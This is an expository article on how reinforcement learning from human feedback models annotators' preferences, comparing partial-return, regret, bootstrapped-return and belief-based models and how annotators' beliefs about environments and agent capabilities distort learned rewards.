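# Modelling annotators' beliefs in reinforcement learning from human feedback

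## What a preference label is taken to mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgements of how the systems behave. A person called an annotator (some papers say labeler or evaluator) picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. After many such choices, an algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what annotators picked. Engineers use the method when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as a clean backflip or a helpful answer. ChatGPT made the method famous. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, now treats it as one of several methods used after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

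Before an algorithm can learn from an annotator's choice between two options, somebody has to decide how the choice relates to what the annotator wants. They do this with a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that an annotator prefers one piece of behaviour to another. In the standard formula, this probability depends only on what the annotator wants, but people's choices also depend on what they believe. For example, a passenger may prefer the longer of two routes because they like the view or because they think roadworks have closed the shorter one, and the recorded preference is the same in both cases.

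### From a comparison to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then compared pairs of video clips, each a second or two long. Each clip showed a segment, which is a short sequence of the situations an agent met and the actions it took. The contractors could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

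The researchers then fitted a reward function, a neural network that assigns a number to each observation and action, so that its totals over the clips predicted the contractors' choices as well as possible. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and excluded pairs that the contractors had declined to compare. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise this predicted reward. The contractors compared new clips of the agent as it improved, so labelling, fitting and training ran at the same time. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

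Language models are trained in much the same way. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps before proposing a shortcut. A model already trained on good examples writes two answers to a prompt. An annotator picks one, and developers fit a reward model to many such choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on.

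The shortcut removes the separate reward model. For any reward function, there is an exact formula for the policy that does best under the penalised objective, and turning that formula around expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so the last term cancels and developers can fit the model directly to the labels.

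This simplifies training, but the policy still implicitly contains a reward function, and the same formula still links reward to choice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) notes that direct methods in general drop the reinforcement-learning step but keep the old assumptions about how people label. Any error in those assumptions therefore affects training with or without that step.

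### States, actions, values and advantages

The rest of the subject needs a few terms from reinforcement learning. A state is the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what happens next. For a car driving in town, that includes where the car is, how fast it is moving, and who else is on the road. An action is what the agent does in a state, such as braking or turning left. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly partly random, by which it chooses actions. A reward is a number that measures how good a single step was, and the return is the total reward over a whole run, often with later steps counting for less.

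The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, so a narrow mountain road has a higher value for an expert driver than for a beginner. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the policy's average in the same state. If the expected return from a junction is 6, and turning left and then following the policy would bring 8, turning left has an advantage of 2. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, warns that much writing on AI alignment also uses "value" to mean a moral principle, and that RLHF papers do not always distinguish the two senses.

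In symbols, an agent in state $s_t$ takes action $a_t$, reaches state $s_{t+1}$ and receives reward $r_t=r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. Its policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is $\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and a $\gamma$ of 1 counts every step equally. Then

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

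$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

$V^\pi$ is the value of a state. The action value $Q^\pi$ is the expected return from taking action $a$, moving to the next state $s'$, and then following $\pi$. $A^\pi$ is the advantage. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest possible value in every state, and its functions are written $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*$. Since no action is better than an optimal one, $A^*$ is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other.

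### The logistic choice rule and the partial-return model

To get from rewards to choices, most RLHF work borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. Each option has a score $u$, and the probability of choosing the first option over the second is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp(\alpha u_1)}{\exp(\alpha u_1)+\exp(\alpha u_2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha(u_1-u_2)\big)}$$

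The second form is the logistic function of the difference in scores. The constant $\alpha$, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the annotator chooses the option with the higher score. At zero the annotator chooses at random, and for very large $\alpha$ the annotator almost always chooses the higher-scoring option. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

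Bradley and Terry's formula does not specify what the score is. The partial-return model defines it as the sum of the rewards inside the segment, $u(\sigma)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t$, where $t$ runs only over the steps of segment $\sigma$. If the rewards in one segment add up to 3 and those in another add up to 2, with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both at 1, the model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, that the annotator prefers the first segment. Fitting a reward function means searching for the rewards that make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

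Small choices in the formula imply assumptions about people. Christiano and colleagues did not discount rewards within a clip, which they note could be read as modelling a person who does not care when in the clip things happen. They also assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better.

The partial-return model depends only on the difference between two segments' scores, so adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes no probability, provided that the segments are equally long. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that such a change can alter the best policy. In one example, an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step turns this loss into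 a gain of 1 point. The model still predicts the same labels, but the best policy is now to stay away from the goal forever. Researchers often force every run to the same length, which hides the problem.

Researchers usually treat a language model's whole answer as a single step, so the partial return is just the reward model's score for that answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) observe in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that this largely removes the differences between rival preference models, which appear when a task has many steps. Disputes over how annotators think about later steps therefore matter mainly for robots, games, driving and long tasks for AI agents. However, an annotator who is wrong about the facts can mislabel a single answer as easily as a task with many steps.

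### Where the annotator's beliefs go missing

The partial-return formula uses a reward function and the states and actions in each segment, but has no term for what the annotator believes is happening. It therefore predicts the same label probabilities for two annotators who want the same things but believe different things. If their labels differ, the fitting procedure can only attribute the difference to noise or to reward. Scattered mistakes will mostly be treated as noise. A mistake that most annotators share is worse, because it shifts the labels in one direction and so changes the fitted reward function. Training will then optimize for the mistake as if it were something people wanted.

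The formula also leaves out expectations about the future. In the same paper, Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a near-certain crash with a scrape. The partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip, because the scrape reduces reward and the crash happens after the clip ends. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers would prefer the second, and most probably would.

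The fitted function need not be anybody's true reward if it only has to predict choices, but the next step of the pipeline trains an agent to maximise it, so it matters what the function represents. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine the case where annotators judge how far each action falls short of the best one. The usual fitting procedure then recovers an approximation of the optimal advantage $A^*$, which the developers use as a reward. They find that this mistake does little harm under certain conditions. Other preference models change the score, by measuring shortfall from optimal action (regret), by adding the return the annotator expects after the clip (bootstrapped return), or by judging actions under the policy the annotator imagines the agent to have (belief-based).

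At least five sorts of belief can move a label while the annotator's wants stay put.

- How the environment works. Two passengers both want to be home early. One thinks that the ring road jams at six and the other thinks that it flows, so they disagree about whether the navigation app did well to avoid it.
- What the AI did. A household robot leaves the living-room floor bare, and its owner gives it full marks in the belief that the toys are in their box. They are under the sofa.
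- Whether the AI's claims are true. An assistant offers two answers to a question about the capital of Australia, and a reader who has always thought it was Sydney picks the wrong one.
- What the agent can do next. A self-parking car starts to back into a tight space. An owner who expects it to finish the job approves, and one who expects it to scrape the neighbour's door wishes that it had driven on.
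- What the label will be used for. A woman laughs at an assistant's rude joke and votes it down all the same, because she thinks that her vote will teach the assistant what to tell children.

The woman with the joke was asked what she enjoyed, but she is answering what the system should learn. In the parking case, training also changes the facts that the belief is about. A car that cannot finish the manoeuvre on the day somebody films it may manage it after another thousand labels. Lambert adds in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that a reward model also combines tone, length, the annotator's culture and the framing of the comparison into its one number, so a label mixes wants with many things besides beliefs.

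### Three questions about annotators

Research on human judgement separates three questions that are easy to confuse here. The descriptive question is how people judge, the normative question is how they ideally would, and the prescriptive question is how to bring them closer to that ideal. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, explains that a normative model supplies the standard for telling good judgements from bad, and that without this standard nobody could find out what improves judgement. When someone guesses a city's population, for example, the standard is the right answer. The editorial *From Is to Ought* treats prescriptive models as distinct from descriptive and normative ones.

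Whether the self-parking car owner's vote depends on how well she thinks the car can park is a descriptive question, and an experiment could settle it. What she ought to assume about its parking is a normative question. Showing her film of its last ten attempts before she votes, or rewording the question she is asked, would be a prescriptive measure. Settling one of these matters does not settle the others. For example, finding that most owners assume flawless parking would not be a reason to want them to keep assuming it.

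Preference labels can't be checked against known correct answers, as estimates of city populations can, so answering the normative question requires first deciding what the labels are for. Knox and colleagues (2022) ask which preference model one would want people to follow, based on how much their labels would then reveal about the reward function. Dandekar and colleagues look for the annotator beliefs whose labels lead to the best policy after training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take a prescriptive approach and try to change how an annotator turns her reward function into labels, without changing the reward function itself.

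### A running example

A small decision problem can separate these questions. An agent starts in state $s_0$ with two actions available. The safe action leads to $s_{\text{safe}}$, where the run ends with a return of 0. The risky action leads to $s_{\text{risk}}$, where the agent must act once more. It then either loses, with probability $q$, for a reward of −1, or wins, for a reward of +1. All other steps have zero reward.

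The problem is based on one that Dandekar and colleagues adapted from Knox and colleagues' 2022 paper. In the earlier version, the risky action led to one of two outcomes with equal probability, so the risk came from the environment. In the adapted version, each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and $q$ is the probability that the agent chooses the losing action when it reaches $s_{\text{risk}}$.

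An annotator compares two one-step clips and says which is better. One shows the agent going from $s_0$ to $s_{\text{safe}}$, and the other shows it going from $s_0$ to $s_{\text{risk}}$, stopping before the agent has won or lost anything. Her estimate of $q$ may differ from the agent's $q$ when the clip was recorded, which may in turn differ from its $q$ after training. Dandekar and colleagues point out that even an agent that would always do the same thing at $s_{\text{risk}}$ can be a gamble to her, because her label influences only the choice at $s_0$.

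## Modelling what annotators expect to happen next

Neither clip in the running example contains any reward, so an annotator who prefers one must be thinking about what comes after it. A preference model therefore needs a term for the future to explain her label. Of the three models with such a term, the regret model assumes perfect play after the clip, the bootstrapped-return model uses the total reward the annotator expects, and the belief-based model uses the future behaviour of the agent she imagines.

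### Regret

Knox and colleagues, who proposed the regret model in 2022, score a segment by adding up the optimal advantages of its actions:

$$u_{\text{regret}}(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^tA^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The logistic rule turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as it does for partial return. Regret is this sum with the sign reversed, so it is zero for optimal behaviour and positive otherwise.

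Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both partial returns are −2, so the partial-return model predicts that the annotator is equally likely to prefer either clip. The second clip has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With a temperature of 1, the regret model gives a probability of 0.98 that the annotator prefers the first clip.

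In an environment without chance, and without discounting, regret has a second form:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

This is the best return available at the segment's first state $s_0$, minus the sum of the reward the segment collected and the best return still available at its last state $s_T$. When outcomes depend on chance, this formula also counts luck. For example, it would give buying a winning lottery ticket a better score than perfect play, even though buying a ticket is usually a bad decision. Knox and colleagues therefore remove the effect of luck at each step, which leaves only the advantage of the action taken.

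The model makes strong assumptions about annotators. It keeps the logistic rule and assumes that annotators can recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues concede is less true where people have less expertise. It also assumes that annotators reward good decisions rather than lucky outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

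In return, regret-based labels reveal more about what the annotator wants. Knox and colleagues show this with their original version of the running example, in which the risky action is equally likely to win or lose and a loss subtracts 10 points. The risk is worth taking only if a win brings more than 10. An annotator who follows the partial-return model without error ranks the winning clip above the safe one and the safe one above the losing one, whether a win is worth 11 points or 9, so her labels can't show which action is better. An annotator who follows the regret model prefers both risky clips, even the one that ends in a loss, to the safe clip if a win is worth 11, and prefers the safe clip to both if a win is worth 9.

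Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With unlimited labels covering every pair of segments, the regret model always identifies a reward function with the same optimal policies as the annotator's own. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal, so ranking the segments also identifies the best actions in every state. The partial-return model has no such guarantee. In the lottery example, it works only if the annotator makes mistakes, because only their frequency shows how large a win is compared with a loss.

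Finding $A^*$ takes a lot of computation, because it requires solving the whole decision problem for a candidate reward function that changes at every step of the fitting. Knox and colleagues approximate the answer by preparing a set of policies in advance. For each policy, they estimate how much of each reward feature, such as coins or road penalties, it would go on to collect. They can then use these totals to calculate each policy's value under any candidate reward function and choose the best policy in the set. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that others skip the reward function and fit a policy directly to the labels.

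### Bootstrapped return

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model works only if the annotator's beliefs about the environment are correct. People often want AI systems precisely because they can't work out the best action themselves. Their own model adds to the partial return an estimate of what comes next:

$$u_{\text{boot}}(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

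Here $V(s_T)$ is the annotator's estimate of future reward from the segment's last state. Her estimate may be wrong, and she need not assume the agent will act optimally. The estimate combines her beliefs about the environment and the agent without separating the two.

Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a chess fan who keeps choosing clips in which the agent captures the opponent's queen, only because she wants the agent to win and thinks that capturing the queen helps. A learner that uses the bootstrapped-return model can record her belief as a high value for positions without the enemy queen, and assign reward only to winning. It fits $r$ and $V$ together, as two tables or two outputs of a neural network, without any planning. Developers then train the agent on $r$ alone.

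### Belief-based preferences

Dandekar and colleagues keep the structure of the regret model but replace perfect play with the behaviour that the annotator expects:

$$u_{\text{belief}}(\sigma)=\sum_t\gamma^tA^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{belief}}$ is the annotator's estimate of how the agent will behave after training. Its action values $Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$ are her capability belief. If she expects the agent to act optimally, the formula becomes the regret model.

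Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car can copy the demonstration exactly and drive well afterwards, but the inland road is better if the car sometimes swerves.

The formula does not specify where the imagined policy comes from. Dandekar and colleagues define it as an estimate of the agent after training, but suggest that people may be thinking of the agent's current behaviour, of similar agents they have seen, or of the best that such agents could do. They use the formula to generate simulated labels and to analyse the damage caused by wrong beliefs. They do not offer a method for inferring both the reward function and the imagined policy from labels, so a developer who wants to correct for capability beliefs has to learn about them in some other way.

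### One comparison under four models

Suppose the annotator in the running example believes the agent will choose the losing action with probability $q=0.7$. She then expects a return of $0.3\times1+0.7\times(-1)=-0.4$ from $s_{\text{risk}}$. Without discounting, and with a temperature of 1, the four models score the two one-step clips as follows, where $v_0$ is the value she gives to the common start state.

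| Preference model | Risky clip | Safe clip | Probability of preferring risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 0 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Bootstrapped return | −0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Belief-based | −0.4 − $v_0$ | 0 − $v_0$ | 0.40 |

A perfect agent would always win from $s_{\text{risk}}$, so under the regret model the risky action is optimal and the safe action falls short by 1, whatever the annotator thinks of the agent. In the bootstrapped-return and belief-based models, the probability that she prefers the risky action depends on $q$. It is 0.73 if she is sure the agent will win, 0.50 if she thinks winning and losing are equally likely, and 0.27 if she is sure it will lose.

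The last two models agree here because of how advantages add up. When each action has only one possible result, and without discounting, the advantage of an action under a policy $\pi$ is $r_t+V^\pi(s_{t+1})-V^\pi(s_t)$. Over a whole segment, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t+V^\pi(s_T)-V^\pi(s_0)$$

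The right-hand side is the bootstrapped return minus the value of the start state. If two clips start in the same state, that value also cancels when the clips are compared. The belief-based and bootstrapped-return models then predict the same label if the annotator's $V$ is the value function of the policy she imagines.

The two models make different predictions about clips that start in different states. Suppose again that each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip, the agent starts next to the goal and steps onto it. In the other, the agent starts ten steps away and takes one step in the right direction. Both actions are perfect, so if the annotator expects perfect play, the belief-based model gives each clip a score of 0 and predicts that she is equally likely to prefer either. The bootstrapped returns are −1 and −10, so the bootstrapped-return model predicts that she will almost certainly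 prefer the first clip. The belief-based model may well fit an annotator who is asked which agent behaved better, while the bootstrapped-return model may fit one who is asked which situation she would rather be in.

The belief-based and bootstrapped-return models also make different predictions when the environment involves chance. Suppose a win in Knox and colleagues' lottery is worth 11 points, and an annotator with accurate beliefs compares the losing clip with the safe one. The risky action was correct, by half a point on average, so the belief-based model gives her a probability of 0.62 of preferring the losing clip. The bootstrapped-return model compares a loss of 10 with 0, so it predicts that she will hardly ever prefer the losing clip. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study a close relative of the bootstrapped-return model, which they call change in expected return. It uses the second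 form of regret even where there is chance, so luck affects the predicted preference, and it assumes perfect play after the clip.

### Reading the labels backwards

Developers use these formulas in reverse, to infer rewards from labels. In the talk slides *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox compares a preference model to a rule for interpreting head movements. A visitor to Bulgaria who doesn't know the local custom will mistake a yes for a no, however carefully he watches.

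The annotator above picks the safe clip 60% of the time. Suppose the developers know that the safe ending is worth 0 and losing is worth −1, and want to infer the reward $w$ that she assigns to winning. Under the regret model, a perfect agent at $s_{\text{risk}}$ takes whichever ending is better, so the risky action is worth the larger of $w$ and −1. Because her labels favour the safe clip, $w$ can't be more than 0 under this model, and the value that best fits a 60% preference is $w=-0.4$. The learned reward function represents her doubt about the agent as a dislike of winning, so an agent trained on it will avoid the risky action even if it could win every time.

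Under the belief-based model the same labels require only that

$$(1-q)\,w-q=-0.4$$

The true values, $w=1$ and $q=0.7$, satisfy this equation, but so do $w=0$ with $q=0.4$ and $w=3$ with $q=0.85$. The model now allows the correct answer but doesn't determine it, because a strong wish to win combined with little faith in the agent produces the same label as a weak wish combined with more faith.

Developers can determine both $w$ and $q$ by also asking the annotator to compare two clips that start at $s_{\text{risk}}$, one in which the agent wins and one in which it loses. Both clips show the outcome, so her beliefs about the future don't affect the scores, which differ by $w+1$. She should prefer the winning clip about 88% of the time, which implies that $w=1$, and the earlier labels then give $q=0.7$. The earlier labels alone wouldn't expose the regret model's mistake, but adding this comparison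 would, because no single value of $w$ fits both sets of labels.

### When goals and beliefs come apart

Marklund and Van Roy ask when this separation is possible in general. In their motivating example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point per step. Trajectory A loses 1 point and leaves the robot at the left edge. Trajectory B loses 2 points but makes more progress if the left edge is a dead end, so a person who believes it is one prefers B. Another person prefers A because they believe the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure.

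Suppose the grid does not wrap around. A learner that has the correct dynamics and assumes the regret model will attribute a preference for having the robot at the left edge to a large reward there. A learner that uses the bootstrapped-return model can instead give the left edge a high $V$ without changing the reward function.

Their theorem rests on two axioms, both about endless futures.

1. There is a reward function that captures what the annotator wants. She prefers one probability distribution over endless futures to another exactly when its expected total reward is at least as high. Since endless totals can be infinite, the comparison uses discounted totals as the discount factor approaches 1.
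2. Her choices between clips match her choices between futures. She has in mind some policy and some rule for how the environment responds. She prefers one clip to another exactly when she would prefer the endless future that begins with it and continues in the way she imagines. In that imagined future, the starting point must not affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run.

Given these axioms, some pair of functions $(r,V)$ reproduces all her preferences between clips. In every such pair, $r$ also captures her preferences between endless futures, even if her beliefs are false.

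The argument for such a pair starts from the average reward per step that she expects in the long run. Subtracting this average from every step's reward makes the total still to come after a clip finite and dependent only on the clip's last state, so that total can serve as $V$. Her beliefs affect the reward function only through the average, and subtracting a constant from every step doesn't change how futures that all go on forever compare. The separation is easiest to see when two clips end in the same state. She expects the same future after both, so only the rewards inside the clips can explain her choice.

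The first axiom excludes impatient annotators, who would accept a worse average forever in exchange for an early gain. It also excludes annotators whose goals depend on the history of a run and not just on its states and actions. The second axiom excludes annotators who believe that some mistakes are permanent, such as someone who thinks a wrong turn will trap the robot in a ditch where it loses a point at every step. For them, the starting point matters in the long run. This is a serious restriction, since irreversible damage is one of the main things people fear from an AI system. Tasks that end are less of a problem if every ending leads to the same final state with no further reward, as one can arrange in the running example.

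Marklund and Van Roy add that their model fixes the annotator's beliefs, although a real person might learn from a clip how the environment works. They also assume that she can see everything her goals depend on. An annotator who ignores the future altogether violates the second axiom, but adding an imaginary state to the model, worth nothing and always entered after the clip, makes her satisfy it.

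A test of the method used two simulated people and a grid of 25 cells. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, and expected it to make progress on 90% of steps and stand still on the rest. Only the second person thought the grid wrapped around, and so gave high values to all the corners. Each compared random three-step trajectories and chose according to the bootstrapped-return model.

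The learner recovered the same reward function from both people, even though their choices differed. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. That is 600 choices per cell in a tiny world, from people who follow the model exactly. Marklund and Van Roy had made this test harder by removing trajectories that ended in the same state. When they multiplied the first person's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, learning became much slower, because expectations then dominated the choices, which revealed less about the rewards. Learning was faster when every trajectory ended in the same state, especially when the value estimates were large. Developers who can choose which clips to show could therefore use clips that end in the same state, whatever their annotators believe.

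### Assuming the wrong model

Nobody knows in advance which model an annotator follows, so it matters how badly each learner does when it assumes the wrong one. Marklund and Van Roy work this out for unlimited labels. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward function agrees with what the annotator wants. In the two regret rows, the learner knows how the environment really works.

| Annotator's labels follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
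|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs about the environment | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with mistaken beliefs about the environment | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped-return learner can handle partial-return labels because it can set $V$ to zero everywhere. The regret learner fails on these labels in a world with two states, one good and one bad. In the good state, staying gives a slightly negative reward and moving to the bad state gives zero. In the bad state, every action gives a reward of −1. An annotator who looks only at the reward inside one-step clips prefers moving out of the good state to staying there. The regret learner treats this preference as evidence that moving is the best action, so it sends the agent to the bad state.

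The partial-return learner fails on bootstrapped-return labels for a different reason. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state worth −1. The annotator adds each action's reward to the value of the state it leads to, so she prefers the first action, which scores 1 against −0.5. If this pair comes up often enough, the learner assigns the first action the higher reward, even though the second earns more. This happens even if the annotator's value estimates are accurate.

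Accurate expectations do harm in this case but not when an annotator follows the regret model, because the regret model includes a start-state term. For a one-step clip, the bootstrapped return is $r+V(s')$. If an agent adds up these returns over a long run, it counts the same future reward again at every step. An advantage is $r+V(s')-V(s)$, so the values cancel over the run as they did in the telescoping sum. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a start-state term to their model, which would let it cover both ways of judging in deterministic environments.

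The bootstrapped-return model also fails when an annotator judges each decision by a mistaken map of the environment, as the row of three failures shows. In the treasure example, she scores moving left from the edge as excellent, and the learner cannot tell that this score came from a false belief.

### Inferring beliefs about the environment

One response is to find out what the person believes about the environment before interpreting her judgements. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this using people's actions rather than their preferences. Someone who drives badly may be driving sensibly given how she thinks the vehicle responds. For example, people tend to underestimate inertia, so they may brake too late on ice even though they want to stop.

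Reddy and colleagues' method starts with tasks whose rewards are known. It assumes that the person usually picks actions with high expected return, given her own beliefs about what each action does. It then searches for the beliefs that make her recorded actions most probable. A single task is not enough to identify her beliefs, because one could explain almost any behaviour by supposing that she thinks every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or restrict the search to beliefs in which each action has a result that some real action could produce.

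Reddy and colleagues simulated users who misunderstood their environment. A standard method for inferring rewards from behaviour failed when it assumed that these users understood the environment, but succeeded when given the beliefs that the researchers' algorithm had inferred. The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred beliefs explained the players' actions better than the real physics did. To help the players, a program used these beliefs to work out where a player thought an action would take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

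Reddy and colleagues' algorithm is difficult to apply to RLHF because it relies on known rewards. They say that it could in principle work without them, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to learn. RLHF developers might still give annotators a few practice tasks with a stated goal, infer their beliefs from what they do, and use those beliefs to interpret later labels on the real task. This would work only if the annotators' beliefs carried over from the practice tasks to the real one.

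In a 2020 paper, *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang made a more direct attempt, inferring both the reward function and the person's beliefs about the environment. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the method models a person who rates a trajectory by how far it departs from what she thinks is optimal. Marklund and Van Roy argue that learning from judgements of trajectories may require weaker assumptions than learning from actions, because a trajectory also shows what happened. A person who sees the robot hit a wall can object to the result even if she didn't expect the wall.

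### Treating an advantage as a reward

The table also shows that ordinary RLHF, which assumes partial return, still succeeds if annotators instead judge by regret and understand the environment. Knox and colleagues suggest in their 2023 paper that this may explain why the partial-return model has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly. Marklund and Van Roy similarly interpret some of Christiano and colleagues' results as evidence that reward functions learned with the partial-return model include rewards that annotators expected to come later.

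In the running example, the optimal advantages are 0 for the risky action, −1 for the safe action, 0 for winning and −2 for losing. Suppose that developers mistake them for rewards and train an agent to maximise their sum. Taking the risk and then winning gives 0, and every other course gives less, so the agent behaves optimally. The same is true in any task and with any discount factor, because the best advantage in every state is 0. No policy can total more than 0, and an agent reaches 0 only by choosing an optimal action every time.

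These numbers can even make learning easier, because the agent finds out whether an action was right without waiting to see where it leads. Across 100 small tasks, Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantages than with the true rewards. But if the advantages are accurate, the extra training is unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest advantage.

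The partial-return model leaves an arbitrary constant undetermined, and that constant can change which action the agent chooses. If we subtract 2 from all four numbers above, taking the risk and winning gives −4, while the safe action gives −3 because it ends the run a step sooner. The agent then switches to the safe action for a reason unrelated to the annotator.

In longer tasks, this error shows up in loops, where the agent returns to a state it has already visited. If the learned rewards around a loop total more than zero, the agent can repeat the loop forever and never finish. If every loop totals less than zero, the agent will always try to finish, even in tasks where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that picked the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the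 sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them.

Knox and colleagues recommend treating the end of a task as a state in which the agent stays forever with zero reward, and including clips that continue past the end. This gives the labels a fixed zero point. In 30 random grid tasks, it moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warn developers not to take their results as a reason to trust the partial-return model, because a bias for or against finishing the task often remains.

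Another problem with belief-based labels is that the two ways of using learned advantages no longer lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the annotator who believes that $q=0.7$ also imagines the agent choosing the safe action at the start, so that $v_0=0$. Her advantages are −0.4 for the risky action, 0 for the safe action, 1.4 for winning and −0.6 for losing. An agent that picks the highest advantage in each state plays safe. An agent that adds the advantages up as rewards gets 1 for taking the risk and winning, −1 for taking the risk and losing, and 0 for playing safe. These sums equal the true returns, so this agent takes the risk and wins.

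Marklund and Van Roy prove that this holds for any imagined policy, provided that the annotator understands the environment. Planning with her advantages removes the effect of her beliefs about the agent, while acting directly on the advantages preserves it. Planning therefore works better if the trained agent can be relied on to win, and acting directly works better if her doubts were justified. Planning also requires a fixed zero point, and labels that compare actions in different states so that all four numbers are on the same scale.

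### One answer or many steps

The choice between these models hardly matters for a language model that gives one answer and then stops. The bootstrapped return adds a future value of zero to the reward for the answer. The regret and belief-based scores subtract the value of the prompt, which is the same for both answers and so cancels. All four models therefore give the same probability, and the annotator's view of what the system can do next is irrelevant because there is no next action. The whole answer counts as one action because the annotator judges the finished text, even though the model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

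Most chatbots hold conversations, and an answer affects what the user says next. Knox and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the training of systems such as ChatGPT nevertheless treated each reply as a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and ignoring later turns. The same program can be interpreted under either the partial-return model or the regret model. Under the partial-return model, nothing in the labels justifies a discount factor of 0, because the discount factor has no effect on a one-step clip. Under the regret model, the learned number is an advantage that already takes later turns into account, so it is correct to choose the answer with the highest number.

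This defence assumes that annotators judge each reply as if the rest of the conversation will go perfectly. Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form. One reply asks two questions about her income, and the other gives general advice straight away. The questions are better if the assistant will make good use of her answers. An annotator used to chatbots that ignore what users tell them may prefer the general advice, for the same reason that the doubtful annotator prefers the safe clip. Training on such labels discourages the assistant from asking questions, even if it could have used the answers well.

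The models differ more on long tasks for AI agents. A clip might show the first hour of a programming job, in which the agent has reorganised the code but fixed none of the bugs. The partial return is close to zero, or negative if the reward function penalises time spent. The regret model gives the hour the highest possible score if reorganising was the best way to start. Under the bootstrapped-return and belief-based models, the score depends on whether the annotator thinks the agent will finish the job. Marklund and Van Roy expect beliefs to matter more as tasks become more complex and their consequences take longer to appear.

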